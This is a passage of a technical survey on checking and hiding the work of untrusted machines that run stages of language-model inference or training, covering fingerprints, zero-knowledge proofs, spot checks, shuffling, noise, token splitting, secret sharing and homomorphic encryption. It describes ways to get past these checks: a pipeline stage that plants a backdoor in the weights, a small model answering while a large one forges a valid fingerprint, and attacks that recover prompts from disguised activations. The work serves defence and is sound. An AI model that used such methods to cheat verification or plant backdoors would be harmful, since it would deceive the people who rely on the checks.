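For inference, a machine can send a small fingerprint of its activations along with the answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) records the 128 largest values in the final layer's activations once every 32 tokens. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial that takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the complete activations for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B.

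The verifier runs the same model over the prompt and the finished answer, then compares its own largest values with the fingerprint. It can process all the tokens in one pass, whereas the original machine had to generate them one by one. *INTELLECT-2* used this method and reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generation.

Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding affects them least. A floating-point number consists of an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The verifier allows for some disagreement but rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

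In tests with different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed between honest runs. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and switching to another model changed at least 125. The tests used models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the method made no errors in them.

The method is weaker against subtler cheats. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow gap between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, though lowering precision is an obvious way to save money. They also describe a cheat that the method can't detect, in which a small model writes the answer and the large model then processes the text once to produce a valid fingerprint.

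### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights. It then proves that a model with those weights gives a certain output for a certain input. A proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of that statement is called a zero-knowledge proof. The verifier relies only on cryptographic assumptions and does not need an honest second machine or trust in a chip's attestation.

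Checking a matrix product can take much less computation than producing it. Suppose someone claims that C = AB for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Computing AB the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. In an old test, the verifier instead chooses a random vector r and compares Cr with A(Br), which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Sumcheck, the protocol behind many current systems, also uses random challenges to reduce a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about a few values. Provers usually handle other functions, such as exponentials, with lookup tables.

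Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang, was an early proof system for large language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it on Llama-2-7B, where a proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. For the 13-billion-parameter version, *DiFR* (2025) reports 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 for the proof. Ong and colleagues list the 803 seconds as checking time, but it is probably proving time, as *DiFR* reports, because checking took only 2.4 seconds on the smaller model.

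Current systems can reuse a commitment to the weights and cover many tokens with one proof. Both papers are therefore too pessimistic about these systems when they multiply the figures above by 2,000 output tokens and conclude that a single answer would take weeks. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a complete answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as a whole. It also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a larger model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for a system that runs on ordinary processors.

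| System | Hardware | Model size | Tokens | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 32 CPU threads | 0.8 billion (GPT-2 Large) | 16 | 526 s |
| Sable | One GPU | 32 billion (Qwen2.5) | 4,096 | 92.5 s |
| Sable | One GPU | 32 billion (Qwen2.5) | 16,384 | 398 s |
| FlashProve | One GPU | 401 billion (Llama 4 Maverick) | 1,024 | about 9 s |

The FlashProve time is an average over batches of 24, and the model uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, each proof covers only the choice of the next token after the 1,024.

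In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. Solberg measured a ratio of 41 to 50, or about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. This is a very large improvement, even though Solberg's baseline was Solberg's own integer version of the model rather than the fastest ordinary software.

Sable needs the integer version because a proof requires exact arithmetic. The conversion reduces accuracy somewhat. On Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

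Sable's proofs are also large, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. They are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that they would leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 MB.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a protocol that needs much less computation. The prover commits to all its activations in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the activations along a path through the network and the weights involved. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. This is a spot check, so it gives weaker assurance than verifying the whole computation.

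Proofs of training are far behind. The usual example is Kaizen, which proves one training step of a small image network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about 15 minutes. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for a version with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own replay method on the same task.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test text, which prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test. The trainer then proves the model's score on that text. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A backdoored model would still pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

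### Using the checks on one stage of a pipeline

Apart from duplicated layers, these methods mostly come from settings where one party runs the whole model. The table shows how they would apply to a stage run by a stranger.

| Method | Works on a single stage? | Exposes weights changed outside the training rule? | Must the checker read activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated layers | Yes | Only if the checker updates its copy independently | Yes |
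| Spot checks | Yes, with a record of the stage's inputs | Only on checked steps, and only if the verifier repeats the update | Yes |
| Refereed delegation | In principle | Yes, if one machine is honest | The second machine reads them all, the referee only a few |
| Fingerprints | In principle | Not reliably | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | In principle | In training, only with a proof of every update | No |

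Refereed delegation needs two machines to process the same batches in the same order, which replicas don't normally do. The network would have to either duplicate all its work, halving throughput, or use the method on only a sample. RepOps was also designed for one GPU at a time, and Arun and colleagues leave pipelines to future work. A stage that fits on one GPU could use RepOps for its own layers, but the averaging between replicas would also need a fixed order.

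The referee would also need to know what the stage received. If stage 2 sends false activations, stage 3 may correctly compute its weight updates from bad data, and its saved weights would match an honest recomputation from the same inputs. This may be why Dolatabadi and colleagues consider checks on saved weights, including Verde, ineffective against false messages. If every sender signed a hash of each message, the referee could trace a bad input to its source.

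*NanoZK* (2026) takes the most direct approach to proofs, with a separate one for each layer. Its measurements of complete layers stop at a width of 128, compared with 4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Sable works at realistic sizes but proves the whole model. If its proving time is proportional to the number of layers, a stage with a quarter of them would need about 23 seconds to prove a computation that takes half a second.

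Repeating the forward pass won't expose the one-stage backdoor if the verifier copies the attacker's altered weights, because the attacker computes correctly with them. To expose the change, the verifier must start from the weights before the training step, apply the training rule to the same data and compare the results. Refereed delegation does this because the weight update is one of the operations it compares. Whether Lu and colleagues' scheme catches the backdoor depends on how the checker keeps its copy of the weights identical. If it computes the updates itself, the copies will differ as soon as the attacker adds anything, but if it downloads the attacker's weights, it copies the backdoor as well.

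Spot checks of the updates would have a fair chance of detecting this attack. If the attacker adds to the weights ten times, as in the original experiment, a verifier that checks 5% of steps has a 40% chance of catching it. If seven honest replicas dilute the attack so that it takes 80 additions, the chance rises to 98%. The verifier would also need to know what the replicas sent one another, because averaging changes the weights too.

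Fingerprints are less promising here because, as Ong and colleagues write, slight changes from further training are much harder to detect than a different model. A proof works better during inference because it ties the answer to the committed weights, so any change to them would make the proof fail. During training, the weights change at every step, so each update would need its own proof.

Most of these checks also expose private data to another machine, because anyone who repeats a stage's work needs its input activations. In Lu and colleagues' scheme, stage 4 sees the activations from stage 2 as well as those from stage 3. The scheme also makes the weights easier to steal, because a machine that checks the previous stage must hold that stage's layers in addition to its own. In a six-stage pipeline, machines 2, 4 and 6 would together hold the whole model. A TOPLOC verifier needs the complete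 prompt and answer, so the check exposes both unless the data owner runs it.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this extra exposure because the verifier needs only commitments to the activations that enter and leave the stage. The proof does not stop the stage's owner from reading the input.

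## Disguising activations with noise, permutation and token splitting

A data owner can disguise activations before sending them to an untrusted machine. The methods that need the least computation are shuffling the numbers, adding random noise, and giving each machine only some of the tokens. The results are still ordinary numbers, so a GPU can process them at nearly full speed. Cryptographic methods give stronger guarantees, but Thomas and colleagues describe them as thousands of times slower than normal inference. Most of the simpler disguises have no comparable security proof, so confidence in them depends on which attacks people have tried.

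### Computing on shuffled numbers

Suppose an activation vector is (2, 5, 1) and one column of a weight matrix is (3, 1, 4). Their product is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 15. If the data owner shuffles the vector to (5, 1, 2) and the weights in the same way to (1, 4, 3), the product is 5 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 3, which is still 15. Writing π for the shuffle and πᵀ for its reverse,

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

Other parts of a transformer also tolerate shuffling. Normalisation depends on the size and spread of the numbers in a vector, not on their order. The feed-forward part handles each token's vector separately, so the order of the tokens doesn't matter.

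Three proposals use this property. *PermLLM* (2024) splits the data cryptographically for the matrix products but reveals shuffled numbers for the nonlinear functions, which are slow to compute cryptographically. It generates one token every three seconds with the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM. In STIP, as Thomas and colleagues describe it, a model's developer gives a server shuffled weights and tells the user which shuffle to apply to the prompt's embeddings, to hide both the weights and the prompt from the server. During STIP's attention computation, two shuffles cancel and expose some results in their original order, so Centaur adds cryptography to most of that computation.

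All three proposals cite the large number of possible shuffles as a reason for security. A vector of 4,096 numbers can be arranged in 4,096! ways, a number with more than 13,000 digits. If the data owner separately shuffles the entries of each of N token vectors of length d and then shuffles the order of the tokens, there are N! × (d!)ᴺ possible arrangements.

### Why the number of shuffles doesn't matter

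Thomas and colleagues adapted their token-matching attack to sort the numbers in each candidate's activation and in the observed one before comparing them, so the original order doesn't matter. In this invented example, the observed vector matches "cat".

| | Activation | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, after shuffling | (0.7, −1.2, 0.3) | (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7) |
| Candidate "cat" | (0.3, 0.7, −1.2) | (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7) |
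| Candidate "dog" | (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) | (−0.4, 0.1, 0.9) |

For each token, the attacker still tests each vocabulary entry at most once, as it would without the shuffle, and does not search the 4,096! possible orderings.

Shuffling the order of the tokens doesn't help much either. Only one vector depends on the first token alone, so the attacker compares each candidate token with every vector until one matches. The attacker then sets that vector aside and looks for the second token among the rest. If the data owner has also shuffled the numbers in each vector, the attacker combines this method with the one for shuffled numbers.

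Sorting rarely made different tokens look alike, although it could when two vectors contained similar numbers in different positions. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, tested the same way as without shuffling.

| What the data owner shuffles | Prompts recovered perfectly |
|---|---|
| Order of the tokens | About 100% |
| Numbers within each vector | Over 99% in earlier layers, slightly less in later ones |
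| Both | 99.0–99.9% (Gemma), 97.6–98.9% (Llama) |
| All the numbers of all the tokens together | No successful attack shown |

In the unbroken case, the shuffle mixes the numbers from every token, so the attacker can't pick out the first token's vector. PermLLM uses this stronger shuffle for functions that act on each number separately. It can't use it for normalisation or for the softmax step in attention, because both depend on which numbers belong together. Thomas and colleagues therefore count PermLLM as broken, but note that a future scheme might reveal only fully mixed numbers.

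Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, still describe PermLLM as secure for open models. They say the user's own machine computes the nonlinear functions on the shuffled numbers. If so, the attack would reveal the prompt only to the user, who already knows it. The attack would matter if a stranger's machine took over the user's part, as a user with weak hardware might want.

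Belikov and Fedotov point out a simpler attack on STIP when the model's weights are public: the server can work out the shuffle by comparing its shuffled weights with the public ones. When the model is private, STIP and Centaur also withhold from the server the embedding table that an attacker needs to test candidates. Thomas and colleagues describe two ways around this. Many models reuse the embedding table as the output head, which the server holds in shuffled form. Otherwise, the server can build its own table from the embeddings in repeated requests.

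STIP and Centaur also rely on a statistical argument based on distance correlation, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. An earlier theorem shows that a vector multiplied by a random matrix and then shuffled has, on average, a lower distance correlation with the original than a single random weighted sum of the original's entries does. That single sum seems to reveal little about a vector of 4,096 entries, so the shuffled vector should reveal even less.

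Thomas and colleagues reply that one number may be enough to pick a token from a known list. They also prove that one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another yet be easier to reconstruct from each other. Finally, the theorem treats each vector separately, but the attack works because each token's vector depends on the tokens before it.

### What differential privacy promises

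Adding noise has a more formal basis. A random procedure M, which here turns a prompt into noisy activations, is differentially private if, for any two prompts x and x′ and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

ε is called the privacy budget. With ε = 0.1, whatever a stage receives is at most about 1.1 times as likely under one prompt as under any other, so the stage's owner learns almost nothing about the prompt. A larger ε requires less noise but gives a weaker guarantee.

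Differential privacy applied to activations protects the prompt from the machines that process it. In training, its usual purpose is to keep people who can use the finished model from learning whether a particular record was in the training data.

A common method adds Laplace noise to the activations. The scale of the noise is the largest change in the activations that a different input could cause, divided by the privacy parameter ε. Activations can vary widely, so a small ε requires a lot of noise, and every later layer has to compute on the noisy values.

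### Noise, dropout and quantisation in tests

Dong and colleagues tested several low-compute defences on activations from the middle of Llama-3-8B. They simulated an attacker who used their trained translation model to reconstruct mental-health questions from the activations. They measured Llama-3-8B's quality by its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | Model's accuracy | Reconstruction |
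|---|---|---|
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | Slightly lower | Almost unchanged |
| Setting 70% or more of the activations to zero (dropout) | Close to guessing | Over 70 out of 100 for similarity of meaning |
| Gaussian noise in embeddings, up to 0.005 | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Gaussian noise in embeddings, 0.01 | Below 40% | Almost unchanged |
| Gaussian noise in embeddings, 0.05 or 0.1 | Close to guessing | Prevented |
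| Laplace noise in activations, ε = 5,000 | Mild drop | Almost unchanged |

The noise levels for embeddings are standard deviations. No setting both kept the prompt private and left the model useful. At ε = 5,000, the formula allows a result to be e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times as likely under one prompt as under another, a ratio with more than 2,000 digits, so noise of this kind meets the definition of differential privacy without giving a meaningful guarantee.

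Their optimisation attack, by contrast, recovered nothing meaningful from activations with Laplace noise, even at the highest ε they tried, so testing against that attack alone would have made the defence look effective.

Thomas and colleagues combined noise with shuffling on Gemma-2-2B. The ROUGE-L scores measure how closely the recovered text matches the original, with 1 being a perfect match, and come from the layer where the attack did best. The last column gives the model's score on LiveBench, a broad test of language, reasoning and mathematics, as a percentage of its normal score.

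| Defence | No shuffle | Tokens shuffled | Numbers shuffled | Both shuffled | Model quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
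| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Without shuffling, the attacker still recovered most of the text when the noise was strong enough to ruin the model's output. The attacker only has to pick the best match from a limited set of tokens, and thousands of noisy numbers together can hold enough information for that.

Combining shuffling with a little noise worked much better, stopping this attack without lowering the model's score (scores above 100% are chance variation). One likely reason is that mistakes spread when the vectors are shuffled. If the vectors are in order, an attacker who gets one token wrong still knows which vector comes next. With shuffling, a wrong guess can also use up a vector that belongs to another token, which disrupts the rest of the search.

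Thomas and colleagues suggest that this combination might repair STIP and Centaur, but they warn that resisting their attack is necessary but not sufficient for security. A trained attack would be the obvious next test, since Dong and colleagues' translation model tolerated noise that defeated their optimisation method. Shuffling only the tokens also seems a poor defence against Luo and colleagues' trained classifier, which identifies each vector separately. If the classifier tolerated the noise, it would still recover the words, though out of order.

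The two sets of experiments also got different results with noise of 0.01, which badly damaged Llama-3-8B's performance but had no visible effect on Gemma-2-2B's. The experiments used different benchmarks, and the same amount of noise matters more in a model whose embeddings contain smaller numbers. A data owner would therefore have to tune the noise for each model.

### HiddenEcho: noise that the user's machine corrects

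Noise added to the embeddings tends to grow as it passes through the layers. To reduce the damage, *HiddenEcho* (Li, Li and Yang, 2026) uses a small network on the user's machine, which still has the clean embeddings.

1. The user's machine converts the text to embeddings, adds noise and sends them to the server.
2. The server runs the remaining layers and returns compressed activations from a few of them, which it has selected for their influence on the final output.
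3. The small network combines these with the clean embeddings and produces the answer.

Each layer of the small network takes a mixture of its own previous result, A, and the server's activations, H:

μA + (1 − μ)H

The parameter μ is learned during training and lies between 0 and 1. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correction reduced the error in the last layer from 14.69 to 8.31.

Li and colleagues use a form of differential privacy that replaces e^ε with e^(η d(x, x′)), where d is the distance between two inputs. This makes similar words hard to tell apart but gives very different ones less protection. The attacker they tested knows the embedding table and guesses the token whose embedding is nearest to each noisy vector. The table shows AUC for three classification tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

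| Task | η | Noise alone | With correction | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 100 | 0.551 | 0.660 | 1.2% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 6,000 | 0.599 | 0.668 | 13.3% |
| Sentiment of financial news | 100 | 0.596 | 0.857 | 1.2% |
| Sentiment of financial news | 6,000 | 0.617 | 0.866 | 11.4% |
| Topic of BBC articles | 100 | 0.648 | 0.732 | 2.7% |
| Topic of BBC articles | 6,000 | 0.803 | 0.951 | 18.0% |

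The correction helped on every task, but the result for paraphrases was still poor. Training took 14% to 33% longer than with noise alone, and the server returned between 0.28 and 1.5 MiB per batch.

Some of the gain may come from the small network learning the task from the clean embeddings. That is useful for classifying short texts but may not help with a chatbot, where the user needs the large model's abilities. The nearest-token attack is also weak because it ignores context. An attacker could list several nearby words at each position and use a language model to choose the most plausible sentence.

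The differential privacy guarantee suits a pipeline well because, during inference, every stage works on data derived from the noisy embeddings, and further processing can't weaken the guarantee. It therefore holds even if all the stages collude, but it only provides meaningful protection if η is low enough.

### Cascade: giving each machine some of the tokens

*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) leaves the activations unchanged but divides them among machines by token. Each machine in one group takes its own share of the tokens and performs every operation on them except attention. In every layer, these machines send vectors derived from their activations to a second group, which computes partial attention results and sends them back.

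The method makes token matching harder because it leaves gaps. Suppose a machine sees only the third, fifth and tenth vectors of a prompt. To explain the third vector, its owner has to guess three tokens at once, then two more for the fifth and five more for the tenth. With a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes up to

V³ + V² + V⁵

trials. For Gemma's 256,000 tokens, V⁵ alone is about 10²⁷. The longest gap determines the cost, and Thomas and colleagues expect that a gap of three tokens is already too much for any attacker in practice.

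That estimate assumes the attacker tries every combination. If a language model's ranking cut the search to about 100 candidates per token, as in the original attack, a gap of three would take around a million trials, which is feasible. Longer gaps would be safer but require more machines. Tokens must also be assigned carefully because attention compares every pair of tokens, so for any two neighbouring tokens, at least one attention machine must receive vectors from both.

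Cascade assumes that the machines follow the protocol and know the model's weights. It also assumes that they don't pool what they see, since together they hold all the vectors. Thomas and colleagues report that it resists two earlier attacks that train a network to turn activations into text. But the classifier that Luo and colleagues trained works on one vector at a time, and Cascade doesn't alter the vectors, so a machine that holds the vectors for every eighth token could probably recover most of those words. Scattered words may reveal a prompt's subject, and a single token may contain a surname.

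Cascade adds almost no computation and doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. Thomas and colleagues report that it is up to 100 times faster than cryptographic inference, with over 150 times less communication. However, sending data to the attention machines and back takes two rounds of transfers per layer, as many as tensor parallelism, so Cascade is also poorly suited to home connections.

### GELO: mixing tokens with a secret matrix

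GELO pairs a trusted chip that outsiders can't read with an ordinary GPU. Belikov and Fedotov assume the attacker sees everything in the GPU's memory and knows the model's weights, but follows the protocol. For each batch, the trusted chip stacks the tokens' vectors into a matrix H and picks a new random invertible matrix A.

1. The trusted chip sends the GPU the mixture U = AH.
2. The GPU multiplies it by the public weights, giving UW.
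3. The trusted chip removes the mixing: A⁻¹(UW) = A⁻¹AHW = HW.

If A is [1 1; 1 2], for instance, the GPU receives the sum of two tokens' vectors, and the first vector plus twice the second. Many different pairs of vectors could have produced the same mixture. The chip never reuses A, so an attacker can't recover it simply by averaging mixtures from different batches.

It is cheaper to choose an A that only rotates and reflects, because such a matrix is easy to invert. However, AᵀA is then the identity matrix, so anyone can calculate

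UᵀU = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH

This reveals how the entries of the hidden vectors vary together. Belikov and Fedotov either use a more general A or add a few large random "shield" vectors to the batch before mixing. The chip also combines requests from several users and runs the first few layers and the last one itself.

They attacked the system with standard methods for separating mixed signals. Without strong shields, these methods recovered some vectors almost exactly. When shields made up 5% of the batch and were ten times the usual size, the best recoveries were poor, with a cosine similarity below 0.28 for 95% of the vectors.

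A trained network did better at the easier task of identifying which of several known texts were in the batch. With weak shields, it put 82% of its probability on the right texts, compared with about 6% by chance. The strongest shields reduced that share to 7% in one version of the test but left it at 54% in another.

Protection also depends on the number of texts in a batch. In one test with four texts of 64 tokens each, a network trained to undo the mixing put 41% of its probability on the right vectors, even though the batch contained shields. Belikov and Fedotov conclude that the main protection comes from mixing more texts. A user whose long prompt fills a batch alone may therefore get less protection than the main results suggest. Belikov and Fedotov also state that they have no cryptographic proof of security.

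GELO's extra computation added 20% to 33% to the time for most batch sizes and 50% for the largest. A working prototype was 5.5 times slower than an unprotected model, mostly because of the time spent moving data between processes. GELO offloads only the matrix products in attention, which by Belikov and Fedotov's count are about a third of the multiplications in a layer's weight matrices, and the trusted chip does the rest. In a pipeline of strangers' machines, every stage that used GELO would need a trusted chip.

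### Which disguises also work in training

Training adds activation gradients, which need protection as well. Decoy vectors, for instance, failed in an earlier system because their gradients were zero.

Shuffling extends easily to training. The gradients come back in the same shuffled order, and common optimisers such as Adam still work because they keep a separate history for each weight and shuffling changes only the weights' positions. However, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur are inference schemes. Shuffling without noise would also protect private training records no better than it protects prompts.

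Rounding, dropout and noise can all be used in both training and inference, but noise causes two extra problems in training. First, if the data owner adds fresh noise each time an example passes through, the privacy budgets add up, so ten passes at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 10. Reusing the same noisy embeddings avoids this if the embedding layer stays fixed. Second, as Jin and colleagues describe, the noise interferes with what the model learns.

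HiddenEcho is the only one of the three newer schemes designed for fine-tuning as well as inference. Its guarantee is weaker for fine-tuning because the gradients sent back to the server depend on the clean embeddings and the true labels, and the noise covers neither. Li and colleagues acknowledge gradient inversion as a potential risk.

Cascade and GELO are designed for inference. Adapting Cascade to training would require splitting the backward pass by token too, and adding up weight gradients from machines that each receive only part of the text. In GELO, the gradient for a weight matrix W depends on the hidden vectors H, so the trusted chip would have to calculate it or disguise a second set of messages.

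## Encrypted computation and trusted hardware

Shuffling, noise and token splitting leave readable numbers on the untrusted machine. Two stronger approaches are meant to hide the activations from it completely. Cryptographic methods let a machine compute on data it can't read, but they are extremely slow. Trusted hardware decrypts the data only inside a protected part of a chip. It is much faster, but the data owner has to trust the chip, and several attacks published in 2025 broke the chip's protection with cheap equipment.

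### Encrypting the link between machines

Ordinary internet encryption, such as the TLS protocol that secures websites, protects activations as they travel between machines. The two machines agree on a key, then the sender encrypts the activations and the receiver decrypts them. Someone who taps the connection learns only how much data passes and when. If they alter a message, the receiver detects the change and rejects the message.

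Encrypting the activations takes little time. One core of a modern processor can encrypt more than a gigabyte per second, so it can encrypt the 8 MB of activations for a 1,000-token prompt in less than a hundredth of a second. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 0.65 seconds.

Link encryption doesn't protect activations from the next stage, which must decrypt them to run its layers. It also doesn't stop a malicious stage from encrypting a false result and sending it on.

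### Splitting an activation into random shares

Secure multi-party computation divides each secret number between machines so that no single machine learns anything about it. Suppose an activation vector is (7, 4) and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 107 becomes 7. The data owner picks two random numbers, 62 and 91, and sends them to machine A. Machine B gets whatever is needed to make up the total:

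A: (62, 91), B: (45, 13)

The sums are 107 and 104, which wrap around to 7 and 4. Neither machine can learn anything about the activations from its own numbers. Machine A's are random, and each of Machine B's was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the activation was.

Now let both machines apply the same linear layer, with weights W = [2 1; 3 5].

| | Input | Output | After wrapping |
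|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | (62, 91) | (397, 517) | (97, 17) |
| Machine B | (45, 13) | (129, 110) | (29, 10) |
| Sum | (7, 4) | | (26, 27) |

The shares add up to the correct result, (7 × 2 + 4 × 3, 7 × 1 + 4 × 5) = (26, 27), without any exchange between the machines. Real systems work the same way with larger numbers. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 64-bit integers and reserves 16 bits for the fractional part.

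This works because the weights are public. Attention also multiplies secrets by other secrets, and there the machines have to communicate. They usually prepare by obtaining shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c, called a Beaver triple. To multiply x = 7 by y = 4 with the triple a = 3, b = 5, c = 15, they reveal to each other only the differences d = x − a = 4 and e = y − b = −1. Then

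xy = c + db + ea + de = 15 + 20 − 3 − 4 = 28

Each machine can compute its share of the right-hand side locally. The differences reveal nothing about x and y as long as a and b stay secret and the machines never reuse them. Every multiplication therefore uses up one triple and requires a round of communication, although the machines can perform many independent multiplications in the same round.

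Non-linear functions are harder still, because applying the function to each share gives the wrong answer. Squaring A's 62 and B's 45 gives 44 and 25 after wrapping, which add up to 69 instead of 7² = 49. Squaring can use a triple, but even checking whether a number is negative requires converting the shares into individual bits and running a small circuit on them over several rounds. Pal, in *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models*, cites measurements in which GeLU, a function in the feed-forward part of many models, needed about 4 times as much communication as the matrix multiplications. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, needed about 15 times as much. Revealing shuffled numbers for these steps is faster, but exposes them to the matching attack on shuffled activations.

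If machines A and B collude, they can add their shares and read the activation. In many systems, including the one Xie and colleagues built, a separate dealer supplies the triples. A dealer who colludes with one machine can also expose the activation, because that machine would learn a and could compute x = d + a. Each stage of a pipeline would therefore need at least two machines with independent owners, which is hard to ensure in a network where one person can register under several names.

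### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs only one machine, which computes directly on ciphertexts. The data owner alone has the secret key. A toy version hides a digit m using a secret key s, a random number a and a small random error e called noise:

b = a × s + 100m + e

The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, and the ciphertext is the pair (a, b). With the key s = 7, the message m = 3, a = 52 and the noise e = 2, b is 364 + 300 + 2 = 666. To decrypt, the data owner subtracts a × s from b, which leaves 302, then rounds to 300 and divides by 100 to get 3. Anyone could guess a key as short as 7, but real keys consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the noise makes them hard to calculate from the ciphertexts.

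An untrusted machine can multiply this ciphertext by a weight of 3 without the key. It gets (156, 998), which decrypts to 906 and rounds to 9, the correct answer. The multiplication also triples the noise, from 2 to 6, and adding ciphertexts adds their noise. Once the noise reaches 50, the result rounds to the wrong digit.

Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, measured this growth when multiplying encrypted vectors by unencrypted ones. Longer vectors produced more errors in the last bits because each sum included more noisy terms. With their settings, the leading 12 bits stayed reliable even for vectors of 8,192 numbers, and that precision was enough for their purpose.

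Most recent encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and treats the noise as a small error in the answer. Each successive multiplication uses up one "level", and when none are left, the machine must refresh the ciphertext through a slow procedure called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses settings that give a fresh ciphertext 13 usable levels. One bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an H100 data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

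CKKS can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so a system that uses it alone must replace each non-linear function with a polynomial or an iterative approximation, which uses up many levels. A polynomial is accurate only within a chosen range. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the ranges from sample text and adds safety margins, because some inputs may still fall outside them.

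*ROSETTA* (2026) combines CKKS with a second scheme that can look up values in an encrypted table. For example, to find 1/x for an encrypted x of 0.22, the machine evaluates a straight-line approximation for each range x might fall in. It then selects the result for the correct range, about 4.57 (the exact answer is 4.55), without learning which range it selected.

Bootstrapping isn't always the slowest step. In a breakdown of one encrypted layer of Llama-3-8B, *MOAI* (2026) lists about 18 seconds for the large feed-forward matrices and 3.4 seconds for three bootstraps.

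One advantage of homomorphic encryption over secret sharing in a pipeline is its resistance to collusion. Each stage could pass ciphertexts to the next, and the machines' owners could not decrypt them even by working together, because they would lack the key. In the systems of Fan and colleagues and of Kanpak and Unat, however, the machines hold the weights in readable form, so the encryption protects prompts but not a private model.

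### Speeds for language models

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 cryptographic systems. The first four rows below come from that review. The others are results from 2026, including those from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which automated the division of encrypted work among GPUs.

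| System | Setting | Model | Time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | Two parties and a dealer, GPUs | 7–13 billion | 23–38 s per new token | 0.03–0.04 |
| PUMA (2023) | Three parties, 20-gigabit network | 7 billion | 164 s per new token | 0.006 |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two parties, ordinary processors | 7 billion | 832 s per new token | 0.001 |
| NEXUS (2025) | Homomorphic, four A100s | 8 billion | 52 s per token in batches of 32 | 0.02 |
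| TurboFHE | Homomorphic, eight RTX PRO 6000s | 8 billion | 21.6 s for a 128-token prompt | 5.9 (reading) |
| TurboFHE | Homomorphic, one H100 | 8 billion | 94.5 s for a 128-token prompt | 1.4 (reading) |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic, one H100 | 8 billion | 366.4 s for a 128-token prompt | 0.3 (reading) |
| ROSETTA | Homomorphic, GPU | GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B | 1.3–6.8 min per new token | 0.002–0.013 |
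| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic, one H100 | GPT-2 Small | 544 s per new token | 0.002 |

Processing a prompt is much faster per token than generating an answer, so a speed of 5.9 tokens per second does not mean a user would see an answer at that rate.

The rows also measure different things. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems had published results that could be compared directly. SIGMA's times leave out the preparation of 255 to 419 GB of key material for each query. PUMA's times are for the second token onward, which probably explains why *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token for PUMA. Das and colleagues estimate that NEXUS would take about 28 minutes for a single query.

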